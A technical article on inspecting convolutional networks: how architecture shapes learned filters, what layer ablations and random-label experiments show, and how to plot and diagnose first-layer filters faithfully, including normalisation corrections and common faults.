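AlexNet is split across two graphics cards, and each second-layer filter takes input only from the feature maps on its own card. After training, the filters on one card were largely indifferent to colour, and most of those on the other responded to particular colours. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this happened in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, although which card had the colour filters could vary. They don't give the number of runs.

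Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, saw the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. In a network with four branches, the filters divided by fineness of detail as well as by colour.

Voss and colleagues propose a feedback loop as the explanation. If one branch happens to start with slightly more colour filters, its next layer learns to use colour, which makes further colour filters in that branch more useful. They did not test this intuition directly, but they did find signs that the division exists even without branches. In InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers are not split, the strongest pattern in the sizes of the weights between those layers separates colour filters from black-and-white ones. The two kinds tend to feed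 different filters in the next layer, so splitting the network may only make an existing division visible.

"Every run" is probably too strong as a general rule. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained 16 copies of a modified AlexNet whose two halves stay separate through all five convolutional layers. The first-layer filters of the two halves differed significantly in colour selectivity in 12 copies and in orientation selectivity in 10. These networks were less accurate than AlexNet, and Tamura varied some of the training settings, so this is not an exact repeat of the original experiment. But the size of the colour difference was practically uncorrelated with accuracy (0.026), so the lack of a colour division in a two-branch network is no reason to suspect a fault.

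Finer divisions also affect what the filters learn. Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, split the first layer into 32 streams of two filters each. Filters in the same stream tended to develop similar degrees of selectivity for orientation and colour, although the design did not require this.

Other parts of the architecture can influence the weights. For example, averaging each final feature map down to one number can cause bands in the weights of the last convolutional layer. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) found that a bottleneck, a layer with very few channels, changed how the network organised colour and spatial information, but only at the narrowest settings. It also found fewer units that contrast one colour with another in networks trained to recognise digits, so the architecture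 was not the only influence.

### What parameter counts hide

AlexNet's five convolutional layers have only 3.8% of its parameters, yet they matter to its accuracy. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct, by about 2 percentage points.

Zeiler and Fergus made a more systematic comparison in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They are better known for redesigning AlexNet's first layer after looking at its filters, but they also rebuilt the original network, removed or resized some layers, and trained each version from scratch. The table gives each version's error rates on ImageNet's validation images. A top-5 error means the correct class is not among the five with the highest scores. The parameter counts are calculated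 from AlexNet's filter sizes, assuming that the layers on either side of a removed layer connect directly.

| Version of AlexNet | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Without layers 3 and 4 (convolutional) | 59 | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| Without layer 7 (fully connected) | 44 | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| Without layers 6 and 7 (fully connected) | 12 | 44.8% | 22.4% |
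| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 10 | 71.3% | 50.1% |
| Layers 6 and 7 with 2,048 units each instead of 4,096 | 27 | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Layers 6 and 7 with 8,192 units each | 153 | 40.0% | 18.1% |

Layers 3 and 4 have 2.5% of AlexNet's parameters and layers 6 and 7 have 89%, but removing either pair hurts performance about equally. Layer 7 alone has almost 17 million parameters, and the network performs about as well without it. Widening layers 6 and 7 increases the parameter count from 27 to 153 million but lowers the top-1 error by less than 2 points.

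A layer's importance also depends on which other layers are present, so it can't be listed as a fixed number next to the layer's parameter count. Removing layers 3 and 4 adds 4.9 points to the top-1 error, and removing layers 6 and 7 adds 4.3. Removing all four adds 30.8 points, far more than the sum of about 9.

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that overall depth matters more than any particular part of the network. The results fit this but don't isolate the effect of depth. For instance, removing layers 3 and 4 also shrinks the receptive field after the last pooling layer from 195 to 131 pixels. The table also gives only one result for each version of the network, with no measure of spread, so a difference of half a point could be due to chance.

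Each version was trained from scratch, so the remaining layers could learn to compensate for the missing ones. The table therefore shows which layers the design needs. Deleting a layer from a trained model tests how much that model relies on it, and the result may be very different.

### The same architecture with true and random labels

The architecture cannot show whether the network learned anything useful in training. The network in the tank story had learned to recognise the weather, and its layer table would have been the same if it had learned to recognise tanks.

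Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, demonstrated this under controlled conditions. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same architectures again with a random label for each photograph, so that a network could only memorise which label went with which picture. These are the results without any of the usual measures against memorisation:

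| Architecture | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% / 82.00% | 100% / 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
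| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

(Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs during training.)

Networks trained on random labels do no better on new photographs than random guessing among ten classes. But they fit their training data practically as well as networks trained on the correct labels, with the same training settings and only moderately more training time. So neither the architecture diagram nor the training accuracy distinguishes the useful model from the useless one.

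The result also holds at a larger scale. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, the Inception V3 network trained on random labels reached an accuracy of 95.20% on the training images and 0.11% on test images, where guessing gives 0.1%. With the true labels, it reached 99.53% and 59.80%.

The one exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The small Inception and the fully connected networks still fit them with weight decay on. Whether a network can memorise its data may therefore depend on a training setting that architecture diagrams don't show.

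A network trained on random labels is sometimes a useful starting point for further training. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained such networks further on new images with real labels. This sometimes worked better than starting from scratch, but in other cases it worked worse because the later layers had become too specialised.

The choice of architecture still makes a large difference when the data and training procedure stay the same. With true labels, all five networks fit the training data and have similar numbers of parameters, but their test accuracy ranges from 50.51% to 85.75%. Automated architecture searches depend on such differences, since they compare designs on a particular dataset.

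A prediction of test accuracy from the architecture alone has to be the same for both copies of the small Inception network. Their test accuracies are 85.75% and 9.78%, so the prediction must be wrong by at least 38 points for one of them.

Mathematical guarantees based only on the architecture have the same problem. Such a guarantee limits how far test accuracy can fall below training accuracy for any weights the network might have. This includes the copy that memorised random labels, where the gap is 90 points, so the limit must be at least that large and guarantees almost nothing about the useful copy. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a problem for the classical theory. If these architectures could represent only simple patterns, they would have a high training error on random labels.

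Recent theory has not removed this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes that guarantees based on the architecture alone are usually too weak to be informative. It lists other information they could use, including the structure of the data, the size of the trained weights and the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. One approach, PAC-Bayes, measures how far training has moved the network from a description fixed in advance. It has produced meaningful guarantees for networks on the scale of a digit classifier, but it requires the trained weights.

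## Plotting first-layer filters without distorting them

Evidence of what training did has to come from the weights, and first-layer weights are the easiest to turn into pictures. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) recommends showing them as they are. But weights are positive and negative numbers and pictures have only brightness and colour, so plotting the weights requires choosing how to convert them. A bad choice can make a trained layer look untrained or a useless filter look strong.

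### Loading the trained weights

The most embarrassing mistake is to plot random weights instead of learned ones. In torchvision, PyTorch's collection of ready-made models, `resnet50()` builds the network with random weights unless the user asks for trained ones by name. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists two trained sets for ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.130% and 80.858%, and warns that the option `DEFAULT` may point to a different set in a later version. The record of the inspection should therefore name the specific set used.

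Weights from someone's own file can fail to load without any warning. The file stores each block of numbers under a name, and PyTorch normally stops with an error if these names don't match the model's, but the setting `strict=False` turns this check off. A recipe from PyTorch (2020) recommends it for loading only part of a file. In the forum thread *What is the strict=False factor intended for model.load_state_dict?*, a user got the error because the names in the file began with "module.", a prefix PyTorch adds when a model trains on several graphics cards. The user suppressed the error with `strict=False` and then asked what the setting meant. With `strict=False`, if none of the names match, every layer keeps its random starting values and the program carries on. The loading function returns lists of missing and unexpected names, and both should be empty.

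The best way to confirm that a model is trained is to run it on a few test images with known labels. Without images, the range of the weights is a useful clue. According to PyTorch's *Conv2d*, a convolution's starting weights are drawn uniformly from between −√k and √k, where k is 1 divided by the number of weights in a filter. Each first-layer filter in AlexNet has 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 weights, so the range is ±0.0525. If the largest of the layer's 23,232 weights is just under 0.0525, the layer is almost certainly untrained. This range doesn't apply to models whose weights start from a normal distribution, such as torchvision's ResNets.

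When Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion filters from 647 public models for *CNN Filter DB*, they had to remove some models whose trained weights had failed to load. They identified these models partly by their filters' resemblance to freshly initialised ones.

### Finding the layer and reading its axes

In PyTorch's AlexNet, the first convolution is `features[0]`. In a Keras model it is often `layers[1]`, because `layers[0]` is the input. The filters should have as many channels as the image, so filters with 64 channels come from a later layer.

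The first layer's weights are a four-dimensional array, and libraries order the dimensions differently. PyTorch's order is filters, channels, rows, columns, so the array for its AlexNet is 64 × 3 × 11 × 11. Keras's order is rows, columns, channels, filters, so the array for VGG-16, the network in Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Visualize Filters and Feature Maps in Convolutional Neural Networks*, is 3 × 3 × 3 × 64.

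Because three of the dimensions have the same size, the software raises no error when they are mixed up. Reversing the order of all four dimensions gives (64, 3, 3, 3), which looks like PyTorch's order, but rows and columns have changed places and every vertical-edge filter appears as a horizontal one. Reshaping the block to 64 × 3 × 3 × 3 without reordering it is worse, because it mixes numbers from different filters and the picture looks like noise even if the network is well trained. To rule out both mistakes, the inspector can multiply one filter by one image patch (nine multiplications in the digit classifier), add up the products and the bias, and compare the result with the network's output before the ReLU.

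A plot can also show a filter's colours in the wrong order. The original VGG networks and Keras's VGG-16 read blue first, so if the plot treats the filter's first channel as red, every blue patch comes out red. The averages subtracted from the input channels reflect this order. In the forum thread *How to preprocess input for pre trained networks?*, a user remembers subtracting 103.939, 116.779 and 123.68 for a VGG network. These are close to PyTorch's red, green and blue averages in reverse order, which are 123.7, 116.3 and 103.5 for red, green and blue on the same 0–255 scale.

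### Arranging the grid

The plot should show every filter, numbered and in its stored order. The Machine Learning Mastery tutorial draws only the first six of 64, which is fine for learning the commands but shows little about the layer. Keeping the stored order makes it easy to find a filter's feature map later, because filter 17 produces feature map 17. A second plot sorted by strength is also useful.

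PyTorch's *make_grid* is a common tool for this step. Its `nrow` setting is the number of images in each row, despite the name, and the default of 8 arranges 64 filters in a square. By default, it puts two-pixel black borders around the filters. On most scales black stands for the most negative weight, so a border in a colour that the filters can't have is easier to read.

### Choosing a scale

The usual way to convert weights to brightness is to make the smallest weight black and the largest white. The smallest and largest weights can come from each filter separately or from the whole layer.

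If every filter has its own display range, a filter with weights of ±0.001 looks as strong as one with weights of ±0.5. A practically useless filter may then show a crisp pattern, or leftover noise that looks like a fault. If all filters share a range of ±0.5, the weak filter's weights span only 0.2% of that range, which is less than one step on a screen with 256 grey levels, so any pattern it has disappears into a plain grey square. A single very large weight anywhere in the layer can stretch the shared range enough to make most of the filters look this way.

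Both plots are worth making because the shared range shows which filters are strong, while separate ranges show what the weak ones look like. The plot with separate ranges should include each filter's largest absolute weight beneath that filter.

A weight of zero should have the same brightness in every plot, but scaling from the smallest weight to the largest doesn't ensure this. In a layer with weights from −0.3 to 0.5, zero is drawn at 37.5% brightness, a fairly dark grey. In a filter whose weights are all positive, the smallest weight is drawn black, as if it were strongly negative. A range from −m to m, where m is the largest absolute weight, keeps zero at the midpoint. Gavrikov and Keuper set the colour range of their filter pictures this way, with one m for each layer. To compare only the patterns, they divide each filter by its own m.

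Software defaults can undo these choices. `make_grid` doesn't rescale unless the user sets `normalize=True`, and most display functions then show every negative weight as black. The Machine Learning Mastery code correctly scales the whole layer to a shared range from 0 to 1, but then draws each channel separately with Matplotlib's `imshow` without fixing the brightness limits. For single-channel pictures, `imshow` stretches each panel to its own smallest and largest value, so the shared scaling has no effect on the figure. According to the tutorial, some filters look the same in all three channels, but in such a figure they would look the same even if one channel were ten times weaker. Setting the brightness limits, `vmin` and `vmax`, prevents this.

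### Colour composite or separate channels

A greyscale network needs one panel per filter. A colour network's filters are commonly shown either as one colour picture each or as one panel per channel. *Visualizing Convolution Neural Networks using Pytorch* (Kumar, 2019) includes both for AlexNet, with 64 colour pictures and 192 single-channel panels.

The colour picture, or composite, uses a filter's three channels as the red, green and blue of an ordinary image. It shows at a glance that a filter contrasts, say, orange with blue. The signs are much harder to read. Suppose that m is 0.4 and zero is at half brightness:

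| Weights (red, green, blue) | Colour in the composite | What raises the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | Bright red | More red, less green and blue |
| 0, −0.4, −0.4 | Dark red | Less green and blue; red has no effect |
| 0, 0, 0 | Mid-grey | Nothing |

The pixel in the second row looks red although its weight for red is zero.

All three channels of a composite need the same m. For example, an edge filter might have weights of ±0.3 in red and green and ±0.03 in blue. On a common scale, one side of the edge is yellow and the other dark blue, which correctly shows that the filter hardly uses the blue channel. If each channel has its own scale, the sides are white and black, and the filter appears insensitive to colour.

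Separate panels for each channel can show whether weights are positive or negative. The best colour scheme for them is a diverging one, with a neutral colour at zero and two different colours that deepen as weights move away from it in either direction. Purple and orange are a better pair than red and blue, which readers could confuse with the channels. Kumar finds that channels of the same filter sometimes have different patterns, which is easy to miss in a composite. However, separate panels spread each filter's colour contrasts over three images, and few people can recombine 192 panels in their heads. A sensible compromise is to use composites for the overview and separate panels for any filter that matters to the conclusion.

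### Enlarging without smoothing

An 11×11 filter is tiny on a modern screen, and many image viewers and browsers enlarge small pictures by blending neighbouring pixels. A weight of −1 next to a weight of 1 then appears as a gradual ramp through grey, even though the filter has no weights in between. Blending also makes random filters look smooth, which many people take as a sign of good training.

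The interpolation setting should be "nearest neighbour", which turns each weight into a block of identical pixels. It is safest to enlarge the picture by a whole-number factor, such as 20, before saving it, so that no other program has to. The file should be a PNG, since JPEG compression blurs sharp edges.

### Plotting untrained filters beside the trained ones

Trained filters are hard to judge without seeing untrained ones plotted the same way. The first layer of the same architecture with random weights can serve as this comparison. A copy of the network saved before training is better, if one exists, because it shows how training changed each filter.

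The untrained plot needs its own m. If the trained filters reach 0.5 and the untrained ones only 0.0525, the untrained filters would look like pale grey squares on a common scale. The reader would see the difference in size but not the patterns.

### Correcting for input normalisation

The plots so far show the weights as stored. In many networks, fixed calculations before and after the convolution effectively rescale the weights applied to the pixels.

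The calculation before the convolution is input normalisation. It subtracts an average m from each colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation s, a measure of how much its values vary. An older edition of PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* gives standard deviations of 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A weight w then contributes

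w × (x − m) / s = (w / s) × x − w × m / s

to the output. The last term is the same for every image, so it acts like part of the bias. The effective weight on the original pixel is w / s.

For PyTorch's models, this correction hardly changes the picture, because it makes the weights in all three channels about 4.4 times larger, with only about a 2% difference between channels. The scale matters more when comparing networks. A network that takes pixel values from 0 to 255 and only subtracts the averages needs weights about 58 times smaller than PyTorch's to do the same thing, so comparing the stored weights would be meaningless.

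Converting the stored weights to weights per unit of brightness can change the picture when the channels vary by very different amounts, as in some satellite or microscope images. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 0.2 and another 0.02. Dividing their stored weights of 0.1 and 0.02 by these values gives 0.5 and 1, so the channel that looked five times weaker is twice as strong per unit of brightness. The stored weights are still the right ones for comparing the channels' effects when each varies by its typical amount. The caption should identify which weights are shown.

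The standard deviations have to come from each network's own settings. The older PyTorch page describes a single normalisation for all its models, but the newer one warns that there is no standard normalisation and that it can differ even between two sets of weights for the same model.

### Correcting for batch normalisation

Many networks also rescale the output of the convolution. Batch normalisation, which usually sits between a convolution and its ReLU, became common after *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) showed that it speeds up training. For each filter, it subtracts the mean of the outputs at all positions in the current batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ (gamma) and adds another, β (beta), so that training can still set the spread and mean of each feature map.

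In the finished network, a fixed mean μ and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), estimated during training, replace those of the batch. An output z of the convolution becomes

y = γ × (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only z depends on the image now, so a plain convolution with a different weight w′ and bias b′ gives exactly the same result:

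w′ = w × γ / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = β + (b − μ) × γ / √(σ² + ε)

This replacement is known as folding. Engineers use it to make finished networks faster, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.fusion* contains a function for it. For an inspector, it can change which filters look important:

| | Largest stored weight | Factor γ / √(σ² + ε) | Largest folded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
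| Filter B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

A looks five times as strong as B in a plot of the stored weights, although B is four times as strong in the working network.

Such reversals are to be expected. If someone multiplies all of a filter's weights by ten and recomputes the mean and variance, the standard deviation of its outputs also grows tenfold, and dividing by it cancels the change. A filter's stored size is therefore almost no guide to its strength. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) uses related arguments against deleting filters with small weights to shrink a network, and works with γ instead. *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also relies on γ. As γ approaches zero, so does the filter's contribution, apart from the constant β, even if the filter's stored pattern looks beautiful.

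γ can also be negative, which flips the sign of every weight. The edge filter from the worked example gives 600 for an edge from bright to dark and −600 for the reverse. With γ = −1, μ = 0, β = 0 and a standard deviation of 300, these become −2 and 2. After the ReLU, only the edge from dark to bright gets through, the opposite of what the stored weights suggest.

Folding has three conditions. The batch normalisation must directly follow the convolution, because the formula is wrong if there is a ReLU in between. The model must be in evaluation mode so that it uses the fixed statistics, and PyTorch's function will not run otherwise. The batch normalisation must also not have been folded in already, as it often has been in versions of a network for phones and other devices, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021). Plots of the stored weights from the training file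 and the phone file can therefore look quite different, although both files contain the same model.

The parameter count in the layer table can indicate whether batch normalisation has been folded into the convolution. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean, which cancels any bias in the convolution before it, so designers usually leave that bias out. ResNet-50's first layer has 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights and no biases. If an exported copy has 9,472 parameters, the extra 64 are biases, and somebody has probably folded the batch normalisation in. AlexNet and the digit classifier have no batch normalisation and need only the first correction, if any.

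*Visualizing Weights* computes gradients to obtain weights for deeper layers, and the same method can independently check a first-layer filter. The inspector picks one unit of the first feature map, away from the border, after batch normalisation but before the ReLU. The gradient of this unit with respect to the original pixels is the filter with both corrections included, whatever the axis order in the file. Two different images should give the same gradient. If they don't, the calculation probably included a ReLU or ran in training mode.

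### The procedure in pseudocode

```
load the trained weights; stop if any name is missing or unexpected
switch the model to evaluation mode
W = first convolution's weights, as [filter, row, column, channel]
put the channels in the order red, green, blue

for each channel c:
    W[all filters, c] = W[all filters, c] / input_std[c]
if batch normalisation directly follows the convolution:
    for each filter k:
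        W[k] = W[k] * gamma[k] / sqrt(variance[k] + epsilon)

m_layer = largest absolute value in W
for each filter k:
    m_own = largest absolute value in W[k]
    picture 1 = 0.5 + W[k] / (2 * m_layer)
    picture 2 = 0.5 + W[k] / (2 * m_own)     (all 0.5 if m_own is 0)
    enlarge each weight to a block of 20 x 20 identical pixels
    label the pictures with k and m_own

repeat for the same architecture with random weights
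```

The corrections come before the scaling because they change the largest weight, which sets the scale. In the pictures, a pixel value of 0 is black, 1 is white, and 0.5 represents a weight of zero.

### When the filters are too small to judge by eye

Many successful networks, including the VGG family, have first-layer filters of only 3×3 pixels. At this size, random weights often form convincing patterns. Suppose we call a greyscale filter an edge detector if its left column is all positive and its right column all negative, or the reverse. Six random signs match one of these two patterns with probability 2/2⁶ = 1/32. Horizontal edges are equally likely, so 1 in 16 untrained filters passes the test. An untrained digit classifier with 32 filters has two such "edge detectors" on average, and an 87% chance of having at least one. In an untrained network with 64 colour filters, plotted one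 channel at a time, about 12 of the 192 panels will show one.

In an 11×11 filter, the same test involves 110 signs, and random weights almost never pass it. A plot alone can therefore give reasonable evidence of training for AlexNet's filters, but usually not for 3×3 filters.

A frequency response is more informative for small filters. It shows how strongly a filter responds to stripes of each width and orientation. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, point out that the first layer, before its ReLU, is a linear function of the image, and that such a system is fully described by its response to each frequency. For a filter w, the strength of the response is

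|H(u, v)| = |Σ w(r, c) × e^(−2πi(ur + vc))|, summed over all rows r and columns c

where u and v are the number of stripes per pixel in the vertical and horizontal directions, and i is the square root of −1. In practice, the inspector surrounds the filter with zeros to make it, say, 64×64, applies a standard two-dimensional Fourier transform and plots the absolute values. Unlike smoothing a picture, this doesn't invent anything, because even a 3×3 filter has a definite response to stripes of every width.

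Here are the responses of two small filters to vertical stripes whose brightness varies by 1 above and below its average. One is the edge filter from before, with rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). The other is a line filter with rows (−1, 2, −1), (−2, 4, −2) and (−1, 2, −1).

| Distance from one bright stripe to the next | Edge filter | Line filter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 3.1 | 0.6 |
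| 8 pixels | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 pixels | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 pixels | 0 | 16.0 |

The edge filter does not respond to the finest stripes, because it compares columns two pixels apart, which are equally bright. The line filter responds most strongly to these stripes, and few people would guess either fact from the pictures.

For a colour filter, the inspector can calculate a response for each channel, or add the three channels first to get the response to grey stripes. A filter with opposite weights for red and green, and zero weights for blue, doesn't respond to grey stripes. The absolute value also discards the sign, so a filter and its negative have the same plot. The inspector therefore needs the picture of the weights as well as the frequency response.

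Averaging the squared responses over all filters tests the whole layer. If the weights are independent random numbers with an average of zero, the expected squared response at every frequency is the number of weights times their variance. Chowers and Weiss found a nearly flat profile in untrained layers, using a closely related measure called the energy profile. With 64 untrained greyscale filters, chance alone makes the average differ from its expected value by about 15% at a typical frequency. If some frequencies get several times the average response of others, the weights are very unlikely to be independent random numbers, even if the filters look like noise.

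## What healthy filters look like and which faults they show

Most people judge a plot of first-layer filters by comparing it with AlexNet's. Krizhevsky and colleagues published a picture of all 96 filters, each 11×11 pixels in three colour channels. Many show stripes or a single edge, at different angles and widths. Others are blobs of colour, mostly in the half learned on the second graphics card. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues report in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) that striped filters and colour contrasts make up most of the first layer in every vision model they have looked at.

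University courses still teach with this layer. Krishna and Pratt (2024) used the later version, which has 64 filters, in their lecture on visualisation, and Farhadi and Pratt showed AlexNet's filters in 2026.

AlexNet's picture is only a fair standard for large filters trained on photographs, not for 3×3 ones.

### The Gabor formula

The striped filters resemble a pattern called a Gabor filter, a wave that fades out towards its edges. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, write it as

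G(x, y) = A × exp(−(x² + y²) / (2σ²)) × cos((2π/λ) × (x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ)

where x and y are the distances from the filter's centre in pixels.

- The cosine makes the stripes, and λ (lambda) is the distance from one bright stripe to the next.
- θ (theta) is the direction in which the brightness changes. The stripes run at right angles to it, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes.
- φ (phi), the phase, shifts the stripes sideways.
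- The exponential is a bell-shaped envelope, equal to 1 at the centre. A larger σ (sigma) makes it fade more slowly, so more stripes are visible.
- A sets the overall strength.

A common extension lets the envelope be longer in one direction than in the other.

Morita and Okuno use σ = 2.2 and λ = 5.66 for some of their filters. With θ = 0 and A = 1, the middle row of an 11×11 filter then has these weights for two different phases:

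```
x          -5     -4     -3     -2     -1      0      1      2      3      4      5
φ = 0     0.06  -0.05  -0.39  -0.40   0.40   1.00   0.40  -0.40  -0.39  -0.05   0.06
φ = π/2   0.05   0.18   0.07  -0.53  -0.81   0      0.81   0.53  -0.07  -0.18  -0.05
```

The first is a bright line with a dark band on either side, and the second is an edge from dark to bright. A phase of π would turn the bright line into a dark one. If λ is much larger than the filter, the cosine hardly changes across the filter and only the envelope remains, so the formula also describes a blob in a single colour channel.

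To measure how well a filter matches the formula, an inspector can fit the formula to it by least squares. A close fit is informative for one channel of an AlexNet filter, where five parameters (seven if the centre may move) must reproduce 121 weights, but not for one channel of a 3×3 filter, which has only nine weights.

### One filter much stronger than the rest

A dominant filter stands out only on the shared scale, where the others look nearly plain grey.

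Zeiler and Fergus found that a few first-layer filters dominated the layer while they were training their version of AlexNet. A likely cause is the scale of the input. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel values it multiplies, and their pixel values ran from about −128 to 128, so these weights could change by large amounts in one step.

To address this, they capped each filter's root mean square (RMS), the square root of its average squared weight, at 0.1. They scaled down any filter that exceeded this limit until its RMS was 0.1. For a filter with an RMS of 0.4, this means dividing every weight by four, which leaves the pattern unchanged. They call this step crucial, especially in the first layer.

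The check is to list the filters' RMS values after folding in any batch normalisation. In a new network, scaling the pixels to a standard deviation of about 1 before training addresses the cause more directly than a cap does.

### Flat and dead filters

A flat filter has weights close to zero and looks like a grey square on the shared scale. A dead filter outputs zero after the ReLU for almost every input. It can still show a clear pattern because the plot leaves out the bias, although people often use "flat" and "dead" interchangeably.

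A short calculation can sometimes prove a filter dead without any images. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the largest output a filter can produce is its bias plus 255 times the sum of its positive weights. The positive weights of the edge filter from the worked example are 1, 2 and 1, so its largest output without a bias is 1,020. With a bias of −1,020 or lower, the ReLU would always output zero, but the plot of the filter's weights would still look like a perfect edge detector. A bias of −900 would let through only the most extreme edges. To catch such cases, the inspector has to run a few hundred varied images through the network and count how often the filter's output is above zero.

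The most likely cause of a dead filter is a high learning rate (the size of the training steps). One oversized step can change a filter's weights so much that its output is zero everywhere. Its gradient is then zero too, so ordinary training can't make it active again. Weight decay still shrinks its weights, so the filter may end up flat as well. The remedy is to train again with a lower learning rate. Deleting a truly dead filter from a finished model changes only the model's file size and speed.

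Empty filters are not always a fault. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make it fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) shows a network trained this way in which only three first-layer filters are non-zero. Although this layer would look like a failure next to AlexNet's picture, the three filters work as thresholds, which can remove small changes in brightness before the next layer.

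### Duplicates and opposite pairs

Two filters with the same pattern waste computation. To find them, the inspector divides each filter by its length and takes the dot product of every pair. A result of 1 means the patterns are identical, −1 means they are opposite and 0 means they are unrelated.

Small filters need a threshold above 0.8. With AlexNet's 363 weights per filter, the similarity between two random filters is typically within about 0.05 of zero, so 0.8 can't be an accident. An untrained digit classifier with 32 filters of nine weights each has 496 pairs of filters, and one or two pairs will exceed 0.8 by chance.

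Pairs of opposite filters are normal. Olah and colleagues write that Gabor filters almost always come with a partner that has the same weights with the signs reversed. With a ReLU after them, one filter responds to edges that go from bright to dark and the other to edges that go from dark to bright. The next layer can add the two outputs to respond to the edge in either direction. Deleting one filter from each pair as redundant would remove the response to half the edges.

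Two filters with the same pattern but different biases aren't duplicates either, because each responds only to edges above a different strength. If the biases also match, one filter can be removed without retraining, as long as its outgoing weights are added to the other's.

A few duplicate filters probably mean that the layer has more filters than it needs. If all the filters are the same, the cause is the starting weights. Filters that start with identical weights and identical connections to the next layer get identical gradients, so they stay identical. Zeiler and Fergus write that they initialised all weights to 0.01, which, taken literally, would have had this effect. They probably meant random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, as in the original AlexNet.

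### Missing middle frequencies

Zeiler and Fergus saw a mix of very fine and very coarse patterns in AlexNet's first layer, with little in between. In a plot, this appears as many thin stripes and many blobs, but few stripes of medium width. They judged this by eye, but averaging all the filters' frequency responses would confirm it by showing a dip at the middle frequencies.

The cause of this fault is harder to identify than the causes of the others. Zeiler and Fergus responded by making the filters smaller and moving them in smaller steps, but they don't explain how the old settings produced the gap.

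### Aliasing

Aliasing happens when a layer with a large stride skips over fine detail. Suppose an image has vertical stripes 5 pixels apart, and a filter that responds to them moves 4 pixels at a time. The stripes' brightness at positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 is

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1

This is a single slow wave, 20 pixels long, so the feature map shows broad stripes that aren't in the image. This map alone doesn't give later layers enough information to distinguish them from real stripes. A layer represents stripes correctly only if they are more than two strides apart, which means more than 8 pixels for a stride of 4 and more than 4 pixels for a stride of 2.

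A plot of the filters cannot show aliasing, because it doesn't include the stride, but it can show which filters are at risk. Any filter whose stripes are less than two strides apart responds best to patterns that its feature map will misrepresent. In AlexNet, these are the filters with fine stripes. To confirm the fault, the inspector can feed in artificial stripes 5 pixels apart and check whether broad stripes appear in the feature map.

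Zeiler and Fergus found the aliasing in the second layer, using a different method. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, starts from an image that produces a strong value in some feature map. It sets the rest of that layer to zero and runs the network's steps backwards. To reverse max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, it puts that value back in its recorded position. It then applies a ReLU and the layer's filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, and repeats these steps layer by layer down to the pixels. The result shows which parts of the image caused the strong value. For AlexNet's second layer, these pictures contained artefacts that Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the stride of 4.

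### What the redesign achieved

Zeiler and Fergus changed the first layer from 11×11 filters with a stride of 4 to 7×7 filters with a stride of 2, and trained the network again. In the new plots, the first-layer filters were more distinctive and fewer looked dead, and the artefacts in the second layer had gone. The error rates on ImageNet's validation images also fell:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
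|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |
| Five AlexNets, averaged | 38.1% | 16.4% |
| Five redesigned networks, averaged | 36.7% | 15.3% |

The redesigned network's top-1 error was 2.1 points lower than that of the researchers' own rebuilt AlexNet, which is the fair comparison. With 50,000 validation images, the choice of images would typically explain a difference of only about 0.3 points. One redesigned network was nearly as good as five of the originals combined. The error from averaging five networks, which depends less on luck in training, also fell by 1.4 points.

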